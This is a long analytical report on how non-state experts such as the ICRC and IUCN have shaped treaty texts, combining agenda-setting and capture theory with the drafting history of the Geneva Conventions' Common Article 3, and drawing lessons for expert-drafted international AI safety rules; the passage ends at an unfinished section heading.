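# When non-state experts draft treaties: what the record shows, and what it means for AI safety rules

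## How a treaty gets its text, and where outsiders come in

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Governments negotiate and sign treaties, but they do not always write the first draft. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation in Geneva, prepared drafts of the Geneva Conventions, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) wrote the first draft of CITES, the convention that controls international trade in endangered species. Since 2024, researchers have drafted international rules for advanced AI, hoping that governments will adopt them.

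These drafters are non-state experts, meaning people or bodies who draft because of their knowledge or their cause and who do not represent a government in the negotiation. To "hold the pen" is to write the text from which the others negotiate. People disagree about how much holding the pen matters. Experts have written many treaties, but only states can legally make one binding.

Most of that law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under article 8, if someone performs an act of treaty-making in a state's name without its authority, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Outsiders can therefore contribute a great deal to a treaty, as long as nothing they do counts as an act of a state.

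### From proposal to adopted text

Anyone may propose a treaty. *The Role of Nonstate Entities in Developing and Promoting International Humanitarian Law*, by Dormann, recounts how the first Geneva Convention, of 1864, grew out of an initiative by the ICRC. Dormann worked for many years as an ICRC lawyer, so he knows the organisation from inside and has some stake in its reputation. But an outsider cannot oblige governments to negotiate. The UN General Assembly convened the conference that produced the Vienna Convention, by resolutions of 1966 and 1967.

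Someone then writes a draft, and anyone can do this. The Vienna Convention covers who can conclude a treaty, who may represent a state and how a conference adopts a text, but none of its 85 articles regulates who writes the first version. For the 1949 Geneva Conventions and their later protocols, the ICRC consulted groups of experts over many years and prepared drafts. It discussed these with the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, then passed revised versions to Switzerland, the depositary (the government that keeps a treaty's official records). Dormann adds that states made all decisions on the outcome.

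A draft gains weight when a conference makes it the basic text, which stands unless delegates amend it. Only states can make that choice. They made it for the Vienna Convention itself, using a draft by the International Law Commission. The General Assembly elects the Commission's members, who are jurists serving in a personal capacity. Delegates then changed the Commission's word "understanding" to "agreement" in the clause on how later practice bears on a treaty's meaning. The International Law Commission (2018) cites the conference records for the view that this was only a drafting change.

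Authorised delegates amend and adopt a treaty's text at a meeting called a diplomatic conference. A delegate normally needs full powers, a document in which a government names the person who may act for it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need this document, and representatives whom states accredit to a conference don't need it to adopt the text there. Experts from outside government can attend if the conference admits them, and they can circulate papers, speak when the rules allow it and talk to delegates informally. The ICRC took an active part in the conferences on its own drafts. The article on full powers also doesn't stop a government from appointing an outside expert to its delegation. That person presumably keeps the same knowledge and loyalties, but acts for the state and so is no longer a non-state expert in the sense used here.

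Drafting ends when states adopt the text, and outsiders have no vote on adoption. At an international conference, adoption requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. In other settings, every state that took part in drawing up the text must consent.

### From signature to withdrawal

An adopted text does not yet bind anyone to its substance. States usually sign next, and where the treaty requires ratification, signature only confirms the text and signals that a government intends to continue the process. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, notes that signature does oblige a state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Under the Vienna Convention, that duty ends once a signatory makes clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified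 has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that this is not unduly delayed.

Consent to be bound is the act by which a state makes the treaty binding on itself. Ratification is the usual form, often after a vote in a national parliament. Campaigners and experts can lobby the parliament, brief the ministry and publish lists of the countries that have not ratified, but they cannot ratify the treaty themselves.

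A treaty enters into force once it meets the conditions in its text, such as a set number of ratifications. If it sets none, every negotiating state must first consent. This can take years. Delegates adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 May 1969, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980. Even then, a treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Its rules can also bind other states as custom, which is law that comes from what states generally do and accept as law. The practice that counts toward custom is also mainly that of states.

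A state can join a treaty with reservations, which are statements that exclude or change the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. The Vienna Convention allows a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it or it would be incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Ordinarily, a state that raises no objection within twelve months counts as having accepted it. An expert's clause may therefore survive the conference and then lose its force for the government it was aimed at. A drafter can write a ban on reservations into the text, but the ban works only if the states adopt it with the rest.

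A state may withdraw from a treaty only as the treaty's terms or the Vienna Convention permit. A drafter can propose a notice period or terms that make leaving difficult, but the government still decides whether to leave. Governments also decide whether to accept amendments, and an amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it.

### Interpretation, and texts that never become treaties

Outsiders regain some influence once a treaty is in force, because someone has to interpret its words in cases the delegates did not foresee. The Vienna Convention directs interpreters to consider the ordinary meaning of the terms in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, along with later agreements between the parties and later practice that shows their agreement. Interpreters may also use the preparatory work, meaning the records of how the text was drafted, to confirm a reading or to settle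 one that is obscure or absurd. They can therefore end up consulting an expert's draft decades after it was written.

The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that an expert's own conduct, like that of other non-state actors, is not practice under a treaty, though it can help in assessing what the parties do. The Commission quotes a ruling by the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal that illustrates the difference between state and non-state conduct. Iran's central bank and several American banks had taken part in the same settlement talks. The tribunal attributed the central bank's conduct to Iran, because the bank was an entity of the Iranian state, but refused to attribute the private banks' conduct to the United States.

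The qualification leaves room for real influence. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on when a civilian who joins in fighting loses protection from attack, presenting it as its institutional position on how to read existing law. Two years later, the International Conference adopted a resolution that recalled the ICRC's important roles and also stressed "the primary role of States" in developing this body of law, apparently as a polite reminder.

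Such guidance is soft law, meaning written rules that are not binding by themselves but guide conduct or interpretation. Soft law has become more common in the law of war because states have grown reluctant to negotiate new treaties, and Dormann thinks this reluctance has left more space for non-state bodies. He describes a range of methods, from state-led processes to expert-written manuals. The 2008 Montreux Document on private military companies is near the state-led end of this range. Switzerland and the ICRC ran the process, and 17 states worked out the text, which 54 states had endorsed by the time Dormann wrote.

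Outsiders entered this sequence at different points in the four main cases. For the Geneva Conventions, the ICRC worked on the proposal and the drafts, then attended the conference where states settled the text. For CITES, IUCN wrote the first draft, and governments adopted the treaty in 1973. For the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, campaigners pressed for a treaty, helped shape the negotiation and afterwards set up their own monitoring of how states behave. The Tallinn Manual, in which legal scholars set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations, comes in only at interpretation. It is not a treaty, since no state adopted, signed or ratified it. This report includes it as a contrast because the experts kept control of the wording and gave up any claim to bind states.

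### Two drafters that are only partly non-state

The term "non-state" describes the ICRC and IUCN poorly. Both are associations under article 60 of the Swiss Civil Code, but they have close ties to governments.

According to the ICRC's *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), the committee has between 15 and 25 members, who choose their own successors from Swiss citizens. No foreign government has a seat. Yet the ICRC has a status equivalent to an international organisation's, and its principal assets are contributions from governments and national Red Cross societies.

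The ICRC also has a mandate, meaning a request or authorisation from states or a public authority to prepare a text. The statutes of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (1986) give it the task of spreading knowledge of humanitarian law and of preparing "any development thereof". The International Conference adopted those statutes and can assign the ICRC further tasks. Its members are the states that have joined the Geneva Conventions, the ICRC, the national societies and their federation, so the mandate comes from states but not from them alone. Each delegation has one vote, which means a country with a recognised society sends two voting delegations. The ICRC recognises new societies.

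IUCN's *Statutes, including Rules of Procedure of the World Conservation Congress, and Regulations* (2023) provide for both governmental and non-governmental members, and list helping to prepare international conservation agreements among its activities. IUCN has more than 1,400 member organisations. States, government agencies and regional governments fall into one category, and voluntary organisations and indigenous peoples' organisations into others. Before its 2025 congress, IUCN (2025) explained that a change to the statutes needed two-thirds of the governmental votes and, separately, two-thirds of the other votes, so governmental members could block a change as a group. The Red Cross conference does not count states' votes separately, although it tries to decide by consensus.

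*Beyond states and non-state actors* (Sivakumaran, 2017) proposes a separate category for such bodies, "state-empowered entities", which are not states but which states have empowered to make and shape international law. Examples include the ICRC, the International Law Commission and the UN Human Rights Committee. States can steer such a body by setting its mandate, giving it their views and judging what it produces. In practice, Sivakumaran argues, they seldom engage with its work, and other lawyers then treat their silence as agreement. If he is right, the drafter gains a good deal of influence without any vote.

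The label is implicitly contested. The International Law Commission, itself one of his examples, lists the ICRC among "other non-State actors". The 2011 resolution also shows that states sometimes respond. IUCN fits the label less well, because governments influence it mostly as members. Still, the category marks a difference that matters for drafting AI rules today. A research group that publishes a model treaty on its own initiative has neither a mandate nor member governments, and these may partly explain the success of the ICRC or IUCN.

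### Legitimacy, capture and quality

People arguing about who should write international rules often use the same terms loosely. Each term is more useful when tied to something a reader could find in a drafting record.

Input legitimacy is acceptability that comes from who took part and how they decided. A government is judging it when it accepts or rejects a text and gives the text's authorship or procedure as the reason. The ICRC, a committee of Swiss citizens who choose their own successors, looks weak on this measure, which may be why it takes its drafts through so many rounds of consultation. Output legitimacy is acceptability that comes from how well the rules work. A rule shows it when courts, armies or customs officers apply the rule to real cases and defend it by its results, even in countries that did not help draft it.

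Capture occurs when a rule is bent to favour those who write or inform it at the expense of those it is meant to serve. An expert who persuades a conference to protect prisoners better has influenced the treaty without capturing it, because the change serves the prisoners. The sign of capture is a change from one draft to the next that benefits the drafter or its funders at the expense of the people or things the treaty exists to protect. The International Law Commission warns more mildly that non-state actors can pursue their own goals, so others must review their documentation critically. IUCN's statutes guard against capture by requiring its secretariat and expert commissions to keep their scientific work free from undue influence and conflicts of interest.

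A self-assigned role is a power, seat or task that a text gives to the body that drafted it. It is the easiest of these things to check, because a reader can search the treaty's articles for the drafter's name, or a description that only the drafter fits, and then see whether it was already in the drafter's own version. The Geneva Conventions, for instance, provide for a Central Tracing Agency, which the ICRC runs. Such a role may be capture, or the drafter may be the only organisation able to do the work.

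Technical quality is how clear, workable, complete and adaptable the rules are when applied to real cases. It can be judged by how many amendments and clarifying resolutions a text needs, and how often people dispute its plain words. *Problems Related to the Convention on the International Trade in Endangered Species* (1996), an early critique of CITES's technical quality, argues that the text had not kept pace with developments since 1973 and that its drafting assumed a hostile world of states outside the treaty, whereas 128 had joined by early 1995. Some of this is the ordinary ageing of a treaty that attracted more members than its drafters expected. It would be hard to blame IUCN without comparing its draft with the text that governments adopted.

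## Why the author of a draft might matter, and why it might not

Comparing a draft with the adopted treaty shows which words governments kept, but not why. If governments adopt an expert's text almost unchanged, the expert may have outmanoeuvred them, persuaded them, or guessed what they would sign. Economists and political scientists have a theory for each possibility.

### The power to propose

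One of the simplest theories comes from votes on local spending. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes in which one body, the agenda setter, makes the only proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. In Oregon, one of its examples, residents voted on school budgets that exceeded a fixed legal amount, and spending fell back to that amount if they voted no. The setter can get a bigger budget than most voters want, as long as they consider the fallback worse.

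The same logic applies to a treaty. Suppose a scale measures how strict a rule is, with 0 meaning no treaty. The experts' ideal is 10. The ideal of the pivotal state, whose vote decides whether a majority forms, is 4. Each state judges a text by its distance from its own ideal, and a state that is indifferent votes yes. Having no treaty leaves the pivotal state 4 points from its ideal, so it will accept any text from 0 to 8. If states can only accept or reject the draft, the experts propose 8 and it passes, leaving the pivotal state no better off than without a treaty.

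If delegates can amend the draft, one of them will propose 4. A majority prefers 4 to any other number, including 8, so the conference adopts 4 whatever the experts wrote. (This assumes the same state is decisive for both amendments and adoption. The analysis would be more complicated for a conference that needs two-thirds to adopt.) Writing the first draft gained the experts 4 extra points only because amendments were banned.

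The outcome also depends on the fallback. Suppose a disaster makes having no treaty as bad for the pivotal state as a rule at −2. That is 6 points from the state's ideal, so it will accept any rule up to 10, which is the experts' ideal. If the fallback were as bad as −4, the state would accept a rule as high as 12, but the experts would still propose 10. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for a new one. On this theory, a drafter gains by having a text ready when a crisis comes.

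None of this requires the experts to be selfish. Romer and Rosenthal's typical setter is a professional such as a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the service deserves more money.

The model assumes a single vote, no coalitions, and a setter who knows what everyone wants. Rosenthal, in *The Setter Model*, later conceded that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. But dropping the single vote doesn't necessarily weaken the setter. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, modelled a setter who can keep making proposals, fitting each one to the result of the last vote. Where policy has enough dimensions, she always gets her favourite outcome, whatever the starting point. Treaties have many dimensions, but the result depends on one body making all the proposals, and at a diplomatic conference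 the delegates can make proposals too.

### Strict rules or wide membership

A state that dislikes a treaty can stay out of it, whereas a resident who loses a budget vote still pays the tax. If having no treaty counts as 0, a state joins only when the treaty's strictness is at most twice its own ideal. A state whose ideal is 1 accepts nothing above 2, so it won't join a treaty at 8, or even the compromise at 4.

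Suppose there are seven states, with ideals of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The state at 4 is pivotal, as before.

| Strictness of the treaty | States that join | Strictness multiplied by members |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All seven | 14 |
| 4 | Six (all but the state at 1) | 24 |
| 8 | Four (those at 4, 5, 6 and 7) | 32 |

If every member's compliance matters equally, the strictest treaty achieves the most, even if three states stay out. That changes if those three states are the ones causing the problem. For a danger that one country can create alone, a lenient rule that every state accepts may achieve more than a strict rule that binds only states that were already careful.

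Experts who could get 8 through a conference may therefore have good reason to ask for less. How much less depends on factors left out of the arithmetic. A country has more reason to stay out if it would benefit from the members' restraint anyway, and more reason to join if it would otherwise lose trade with them.

### The pull of a single text

A draft's author can matter because changing a text takes effort and allies. The simple model leaves this out, and it implies that the author should hardly matter because most conferences allow amendments. The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which opened in 1973 with a long list of proposals and no agreed draft, shows how much difference the effort and allies can make. In 1975 the conference asked the chairmen of its three main committees each to write a single negotiating text, meaning one version of every article in place of rival alternatives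 (United Nations 2014). The chairmen had no instructions on substance, so they could pick among the proposals or write something of their own.

Officially, these texts committed nobody. A United Nations note issued with them called the text a "procedural device" and preserved every delegation's right to propose amendments. But delegations found the texts hard to change, and the chairmen and the conference president largely decided whether to revise them. From 1977 the conference's officers agreed to make no revision without widespread and substantial support. Anyone who wanted a change therefore had to win that support, and if delegations stayed silent, the existing wording remained.

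One episode suggests that a draft can become the official negotiating text partly by accident of timing. Stevenson and Oxman (1975), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, report that the chairman of a working group on seabed mining first wrote a draft that largely reflected the positions of developing countries. He then consulted widely and prepared a compromise, but it missed the deadline for inclusion in the negotiating text. The first draft, which became the official text, reserved six of 36 seats on the governing council for states with major investments, technology or mineral imports, and required a majority of two-thirds plus one for important decisions. The compromise gave nine seats to developed countries and required a three-quarters majority. Stevenson had led the American delegation and Oxman had served on it, so they had reasons to prefer the compromise,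 but their account of the missed deadline is still useful evidence that timing mattered.

Buzan (1981), in *Negotiating by Consensus*, thought a single text was likely to influence any final agreement substantially, but had to reflect the main trends of opinion to be useful. If a chairman ignored those opinions, nobody would negotiate from his text. The chairmen also held an office that the conference had given them. An outside expert's draft has no such influence until states choose to work from it.

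### Experts who change what states want

The argument so far has assumed that each state knows its own ideal, but on technical subjects it may not. A foreign ministry in the 1980s could not easily work out its national interest in the ozone layer without asking scientists what was happening to the layer.

Haas (1992) built a theory on this uncertainty in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international cooperation. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about the causes of a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project they think will improve human welfare. Governments turn to these experts when a problem is complex, especially after a crisis or a failed policy. The experts explain the causes,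 and officials infer their country's interests from the explanation. Some experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views can outlast the crisis.

In the numerical example, this kind of influence changes the states' ideals. If experts convince the pivotal state that the danger is greater than it thought, its ideal might rise from 4 to 7. An open conference would then adopt 7, even with every delegate free to amend the draft. Persuasion also eases the choice between strict rules and wide membership, because a reluctant state whose ideal rises from 1 to 4 will accept a treaty at 8. An expert who can persuade states in this way has little need to write the draft, although a draft is a convenient way to present the diagnosis.

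In *The emergence of cooperation*, from the same issue, Adler (1992) argues that a group of American experts played a key role in creating an internationally shared idea of nuclear arms control. The group consisted of several factions that agreed mainly on whom they opposed, so an expert community may not need to be very united to have influence.

Haas cautions that how far states follow experts still depends heavily on the distribution of power between those states. Some of the research he draws on suggests that leaders defer only to advice that serves aims they already have. Expert consensus may also count against a treaty. Efforts to negotiate international commodity agreements, for example, collapsed after new knowledge suggested that cooperation would bring no joint gains.

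In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) reviewed two decades of research and found that most of it consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists. This weakens the evidence for the theory, because researchers who pick cases where experts were prominent will tend to find that experts mattered.

### Writing what states will accept

The main counterargument is that drafters can anticipate all this. Experts who expect delegates to cut a draft from 10 to 4 may write 4 from the start, to save time and keep their reputation for good judgement. The conference then adopts their text unchanged. A reader who sees only the draft and the treaty would think the experts had complete control, even though the treaty is exactly what the pivotal state wanted.

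Political scientists call this the problem of anticipated reactions. It applies even when the draft is closed to amendment, as in the first example, where the experts wanted 10 but wrote 8. Experienced drafters know the problem well. Jean Pictet, who led much of the Red Cross's drafting work, advised being realistic about what governments would accept.

Experts who fill a draft with concessions to governments can still influence the treaty. A body that has consulted governments for years may find terms that they will accept but would have missed or reached much later on their own. Experts may also give way on the clauses that governments watch and keep their own preferences in the rest. Both are real contributions, but they are smaller than they appear when governments adopt the draft intact.

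### Capture by interest and capture by outlook

The classic account of capture is about money. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. He expected that any industry with enough political power would use the state to keep out new competitors. His evidence included American limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains, a difference that damage to roads could hardly explain.

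Most captured rules are harder to spot than that one. Critics have also found Stigler's general claim too strong, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket put this first among the article's weaknesses. A milder version may be more useful for treaties. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules which improve health or safety overall can still protect large firms from small ones. American requirements for testing medicines are expensive to meet, and an established company can bear the cost more easily than a small innovator. A treaty clause that requires costly safety tests may therefore protect the public and also benefit the big company that proposed it.

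Unpaid experts with nothing to sell may still be open to capture, for reasons Kwak (2014) gives in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. He wanted to explain why American bank regulators, many of whom seem to have sincerely believed that deregulation was good for the public, adopted so many of the banks' preferred policies before 2008. He suggests that people tend to favour positions held by those they see as their own kind, those they look up to, and those they meet socially. Even meaningless status can have an effect. In one experiment he cites, researchers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in fact more or less at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

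Kwak was writing about officials, but these mechanisms do not depend on holding public office or drawing a salary. A researcher who drafts AI rules for free may have studied with people at the companies the rules would cover, and may want their respect. Experts can also influence governments in this way, if delegates defer to a famous professor on matters outside the professor's field. The influence does not have to favour business. Kwak mentions that critics have accused the US Environmental Protection Agency of capture by environmental groups, a charge that other scholars have rebutted.

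Cultural capture closely resembles Haas's account of expert influence. In both, officials face a hard technical question and adopt the views of people they trust. The difference is whether that trust is based on evidence or on status and friendship, and an outsider can rarely tell which. Kwak admits that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he again conceded that good data are hard to find. The risk of cultural capture is therefore a reason for caution about who drafts, but a poor basis for accusing any particular drafter.

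### Whether state consent cures the problem

Defenders of expert drafting have a short answer to worries about authorship, which is that states decide. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it.
2. Before consenting, each state can read the draft, propose changes and refuse the result.
3. A state that accepts a text after such an opportunity makes the content its own, whoever wrote it.
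4. So a defect in the author's standing, such as having no mandate or representing nobody, does not carry over into the rule.

The opening premise is sound as a statement of treaty law, but in practice a successful treaty also puts pressure on states that never joined. The United Nations observes that states generally judge one another's conduct by the Law of the Sea Convention, even when the state being judged is not a party.

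The claim that every state can read, change and refuse a draft is harder to defend. A large foreign ministry can send specialists to every working group, while a small one may send two diplomats to cover the whole conference. Lupia (1992) adapted the setter model to voters who understand the status quo better than the new proposal and are unsure what its author wants. Endorsements from people they trust then become important. A small delegation may likewise follow a regional ally, or the experts themselves. This is a weakness, but experts don't cause it, since the same delegation would struggle just as much with a draft from the United States or China, which might be more one-sided.

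States also have less freedom to propose changes once a text becomes the default. By the later years of the Law of the Sea negotiations, a state needed widespread support to alter a clause, and the convention allowed only the reservations its articles permitted, so governments had to accept or refuse a package. A state's consent may then show only that the text left it no worse off. In the setter example, the pivotal state consents to a treaty at 8 although it would have preferred 4 and gains nothing compared with having no treaty.

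Much of a treaty's content may not be settled when a state consents to it, which is a problem for the idea that consent makes the content the state's own. The body that wrote a treaty may later publish guidance on what the words mean, and lawyers may then read a government's silence as agreement, as Sivakumaran argues. Amendment clauses raise a similar problem. The United Nations record of one Law of the Sea meeting describes a proposal that later changes to the seabed rules should take effect only once every party had ratified them. The proposal's sponsors evidently feared that consenting to the treaty could commit them to rules that nobody had yet written.

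The conclusion therefore holds for legal authority but is much weaker for anything else. Ratification can make an expert's clause binding, but it can't fix vague or self-serving wording. Governments also consent on behalf of people who had no say, and a bad rule may harm the prisoners or patients it is supposed to protect. Whether citizens care who took part in the drafting is a separate question, which researchers have tested with survey experiments.

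### What would tell the theories apart

The table below uses the numbers from the setter example to show what to look for in a drafting record. In each row, the experts privately want 10 and the pivotal state starts at 4.

| Explanation | Experts' draft | Pivotal state's ideal after the talks | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts control the only proposal | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Delegates rewrite the draft | 10 | 4 | 4 |
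| Experts write what states will accept | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Experts persuade the state | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The draft survives intact in three of the four rows, so the share of an expert's words that reach the final treaty is a poor measure of the expert's power. Internal papers and early private drafts are more informative because they can show what the experts wanted before they scaled back their proposals. Government instructions, speeches or counter-proposals from before the draft circulated are also more informative because they can show whether states changed their minds or merely gave in. Haas also recommends comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, before, during and after the experts' involvement.

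Comparing the clauses that governments fought over with those they barely noticed can also help explain why a draft's wording survives. *Issue Salience And Controversy* (2015), a study of UN negotiations, starts from the hypothesis that chairs have less room to pursue their own aims when an issue is prominent and divisive, because the parties watch them more closely. If a draft's wording survives mainly because it is the default, it should survive best in the clauses that drew little attention and change in the contested ones. If the drafters mostly anticipated what states would accept, the contested clauses should survive too, because the drafters trimmed them most carefully beforehand.

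Material capture should show up in the drafts as clauses that bring the drafter or its funders money, work or protection from competitors. Cultural capture leaves no payment to trace, so the best test for it would be to give the same brief to two groups of equally qualified drafters, one close to the regulated industry and one not, and compare their clauses.

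## Drafting records: the Red Cross and the Geneva Conventions

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 cover soldiers wounded on land (First), the wounded and shipwrecked at sea (Second), prisoners of war (Third) and civilians (Fourth). Their drafting records are unusually complete. The ICRC has listed the documents from every stage, from a 1934 draft to the committee minutes of 1949, so a reader can compare the versions to see what changed.

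Comparing drafts can show when a change was made. If a phrase appears in the draft of May 1948 and is missing in August, the conference that met in between must have removed it. Comparison can also show that the ICRC wrote down an idea before any government proposed it. Even the official minutes are a poor guide to motives. The historian van Dijk (2022), in *Preparing for War*, found that the public minutes had been heavily edited and that the delegates' confidential reports gave a very different picture. Delegates settled many key points informally, and governments tried to leave no written record on some controversial matters.

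The ICRC's own files also disappointed him because they contain little about disagreements within the drafting team under Jean Pictet, who thought that the making of humanitarian law should remain anonymous. British papers are plentiful because the British government gave its delegates strict instructions and expected regular reports. Britain may therefore look more important, or more obstructive, than governments that wrote less down.

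### Three years of consultation

On 15 February 1945, before the war was over, the ICRC sent governments and national Red Cross societies a memorandum saying that it would prepare new and revised conventions and asking them to collect material. The ICRC's *Draft Revised or New Conventions for the Protection of War Victims* (1948) describes the meetings that followed. In the summer of 1946, 145 delegates from the national societies of 50 countries discussed the ICRC's first proposals. In April 1947, 70 representatives of 15 governments revised the three existing conventions and agreed on a preliminary draft of a new one on civilians. The ICRC then met some of the governments that had missed the April meeting, and a commission of national societies gave its general approval in September.

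The ICRC circulated the resulting drafts in May 1948. The International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments and national societies both vote, amended and approved them in Stockholm that August. The amended drafts then went to the diplomatic conference that opened in Geneva on 21 April 1949.

"The ICRC's draft" is a loose description, because government experts had worked on the text two years before the conference. The ICRC said in 1948 that experts had already approved most of its proposals. A clause from May 1948 that reached the treaty unchanged may therefore be one that government experts had accepted in 1947.

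The consultation involved many participants from a narrow range of countries. According to van Dijk, the ICRC at first invited only signatories of the 1942 United Nations Declaration to the government meeting. For the diplomatic conference, the Swiss government invited only recognised states that had signed an earlier Geneva Convention, which excluded movements fighting colonial rule, such as the Indonesian republicans. The Swiss hosts thought that most non-Europeans had less experience of applying the laws of war. The Soviet Union chose to stay away until 1949. Burra (2026) argues in *The adoption of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* that an older divide between European and non-European peoples shaped key features of the conventions.

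In February 1949 the ICRC sent governments its last comments, *Revised and New Draft Conventions for the Protection of War Victims*. Much of it is proofreading, because the Stockholm conference had run out of time to tidy the text after amending it. A paragraph on requisitioned civilian vehicles had been left out by mistake. One rule, which government experts had suggested in 1947, required medical staff from a neutral country to have identity papers before leaving home, although only the army they were going to help could issue them.

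Corrections like these contribute to technical quality, and only someone who had read all the drafts closely would have found them. Governments did not make every correction. The paragraph on vehicles returned in article 35 of the First Convention, but article 27 still requires neutral medical staff to have their identity cards before they leave home.

### The civil war clause

Before 1949, the laws of war formally applied to a civil war only if a government recognised the rebels as belligerents, which governments rarely wanted to do. No Geneva Convention covered civil wars, although some law on them did exist, as Greenman (2020) points out in *Common Article 3 at 70*. The Red Cross had been trying to change this for decades. In 1912 its international conference received a draft convention on aid in civil wars and refused to discuss it. Resolutions in 1921 and 1938 went further but were not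 binding.

In *Timelines, borderlines and conflicts*, Bartels (2009) traces the later versions of the clause. He was a legal adviser at the Netherlands Red Cross, but he relies heavily on the official record and corrects the ICRC's account of it. The table follows the clause in the convention on wounded soldiers.

| Version | Conflicts covered | What each side must apply | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
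| Government experts, April 1947 | Civil wars | The convention's principles | The other side does the same |
| ICRC, May 1948 | All non-international conflicts, "especially" civil wars, colonial conflicts and wars of religion | The convention's principles | None |
| Stockholm, August 1948 | All non-international conflicts | The convention's provisions | None |
| French amendment, April 1949 | Conflicts with an organised opposing force that answers to an authority in a defined territory | The convention's provisions | The opposing side has the means to observe and enforce them |
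| Common Article 3, August 1949 | All non-international conflicts | A short list of minimum protections | None |

The change between the first two rows is the best evidence that the ICRC's control of the text mattered. Government experts had approved a condition of reciprocity, but the ICRC removed it after the meeting. It explained that the condition might make the clause worthless, since either side could always claim that its enemy was breaking the rules. The final article has no such condition.

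The same ICRC draft stated that applying the convention would not change the legal status of the parties, so a government could treat rebels humanely without recognising them. The treaty also kept the substance of that sentence, but the idea came from a government delegation at the 1947 meeting. A reader who saw only the 1948 draft and the treaty would credit the ICRC with both.

The Stockholm conference then made the clause stricter than the ICRC had asked for. It changed "principles" to "provisions", which replaced a general duty that governments could interpret for themselves with a duty to apply every article. It also deleted the list of examples, and Bartels thinks this deletion widened the clause. The votes of the national societies may have helped these changes pass.

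Governments were less willing to accept the clause in Geneva. Britain objected that it would "strike at the root of national sovereignty", and France feared that it would protect mere disorder and banditry. The United States, Australia and Greece wanted to write the conditions for recognising belligerents into the text, and Greece proposed that a majority of the UN Security Council should also have to recognise the rebels. Norway defended the Stockholm text, with support from the Soviet Union, Mexico and others.

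A special committee of twelve states met over eleven weeks. It voted to cover internal conflicts but rejected the Stockholm wording. That left it to choose between applying the full conventions to a few serious civil wars and applying a few rules to all of them. The second option became Common Article 3, so called because it appears in all four conventions. The article protects people taking no active part in the fighting and prohibits murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentences without a proper trial.

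The conference adopted the compromise by 34 votes to 12, with one abstention. The ICRC would have preferred the Stockholm text but gave the compromise its full support. The Red Cross had done much to put the subject before the delegates, but the delegates rewrote the draft.

The minutes do not always explain why the wording changed. The Stockholm text covered conflicts in the territory of "one or more" parties, while the final text has only "one", and Bartels found no discussion of the change. He suspects that the delegates thought "or more" unnecessary because everyone had purely internal wars in mind. The omission mattered in 2006, when the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the article applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda, which crossed several borders. The Bush administration read "one" literally, but the court disagreed and applied the article.

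### Why Britain and France gave way

Mantilla (2018), in *Forum Isolation*, used archives from several countries to explain why Britain and France, the most determined opponents of Common Article 3, ended up supporting it. The Lauterpacht Centre for International Law's (2020) summary of his research describes an improvised coalition of small European and a few Latin American states. With the Spanish Civil War in mind, they were ready to extend the law to internal conflicts. Britain and France were isolated and feared being seen as inhumane, so they came to support the article and even took a leading role. Behind the scenes, they protected themselves by making the wording ambiguous. The article never defines the conflicts it covers, and Mantilla argues that this later helped governments avoid applying it.

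Lovat (2020), in *Negotiating Common Article 3 (1949)*, gives more weight to argument. He sees the text as a balance of symbolic benefits and drawbacks, which delegations reached mainly by disputing principles and using moral and technical persuasion. They negotiated against the background of the Cold War and the end of empire.

The difference matters for the influence of experts, because a body without a vote can persuade governments but has fewer ways to isolate them. At the conference, the ICRC argued against the French amendment on the ground that warring sides had already applied the conventions, fully or in part, in conflicts that would have failed the French test. The test was dropped, but if Britain and France had really changed their minds, they would have had little reason to make the article vaguer in private. Mantilla's explanation fits those two governments better, though Lovat's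 may fit delegations with less at stake.

Some states may have voted for the article because they thought it demanded little. The committee's report to the full conference explained that the article covered civil war, not "a mere riot or disturbances caused by bandits". Bartels notes that the states that had wanted strict conditions had either changed their minds or thought the conditions were implied.

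The voting record can't settle the question, because the last stage included a secret ballot. Van Dijk's *The Great Humanitarian* (2019) confirms that the Netherlands and Canada backed a Burmese motion to delete the article, and suggests that several others probably did. It is unclear how Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union voted. Any government that had supported the article only for fear of public shame could vote against it in secret. Evidently too few did so to defeat it, though by then its vague wording had also made it safer to accept.

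### The articles on punishing violations

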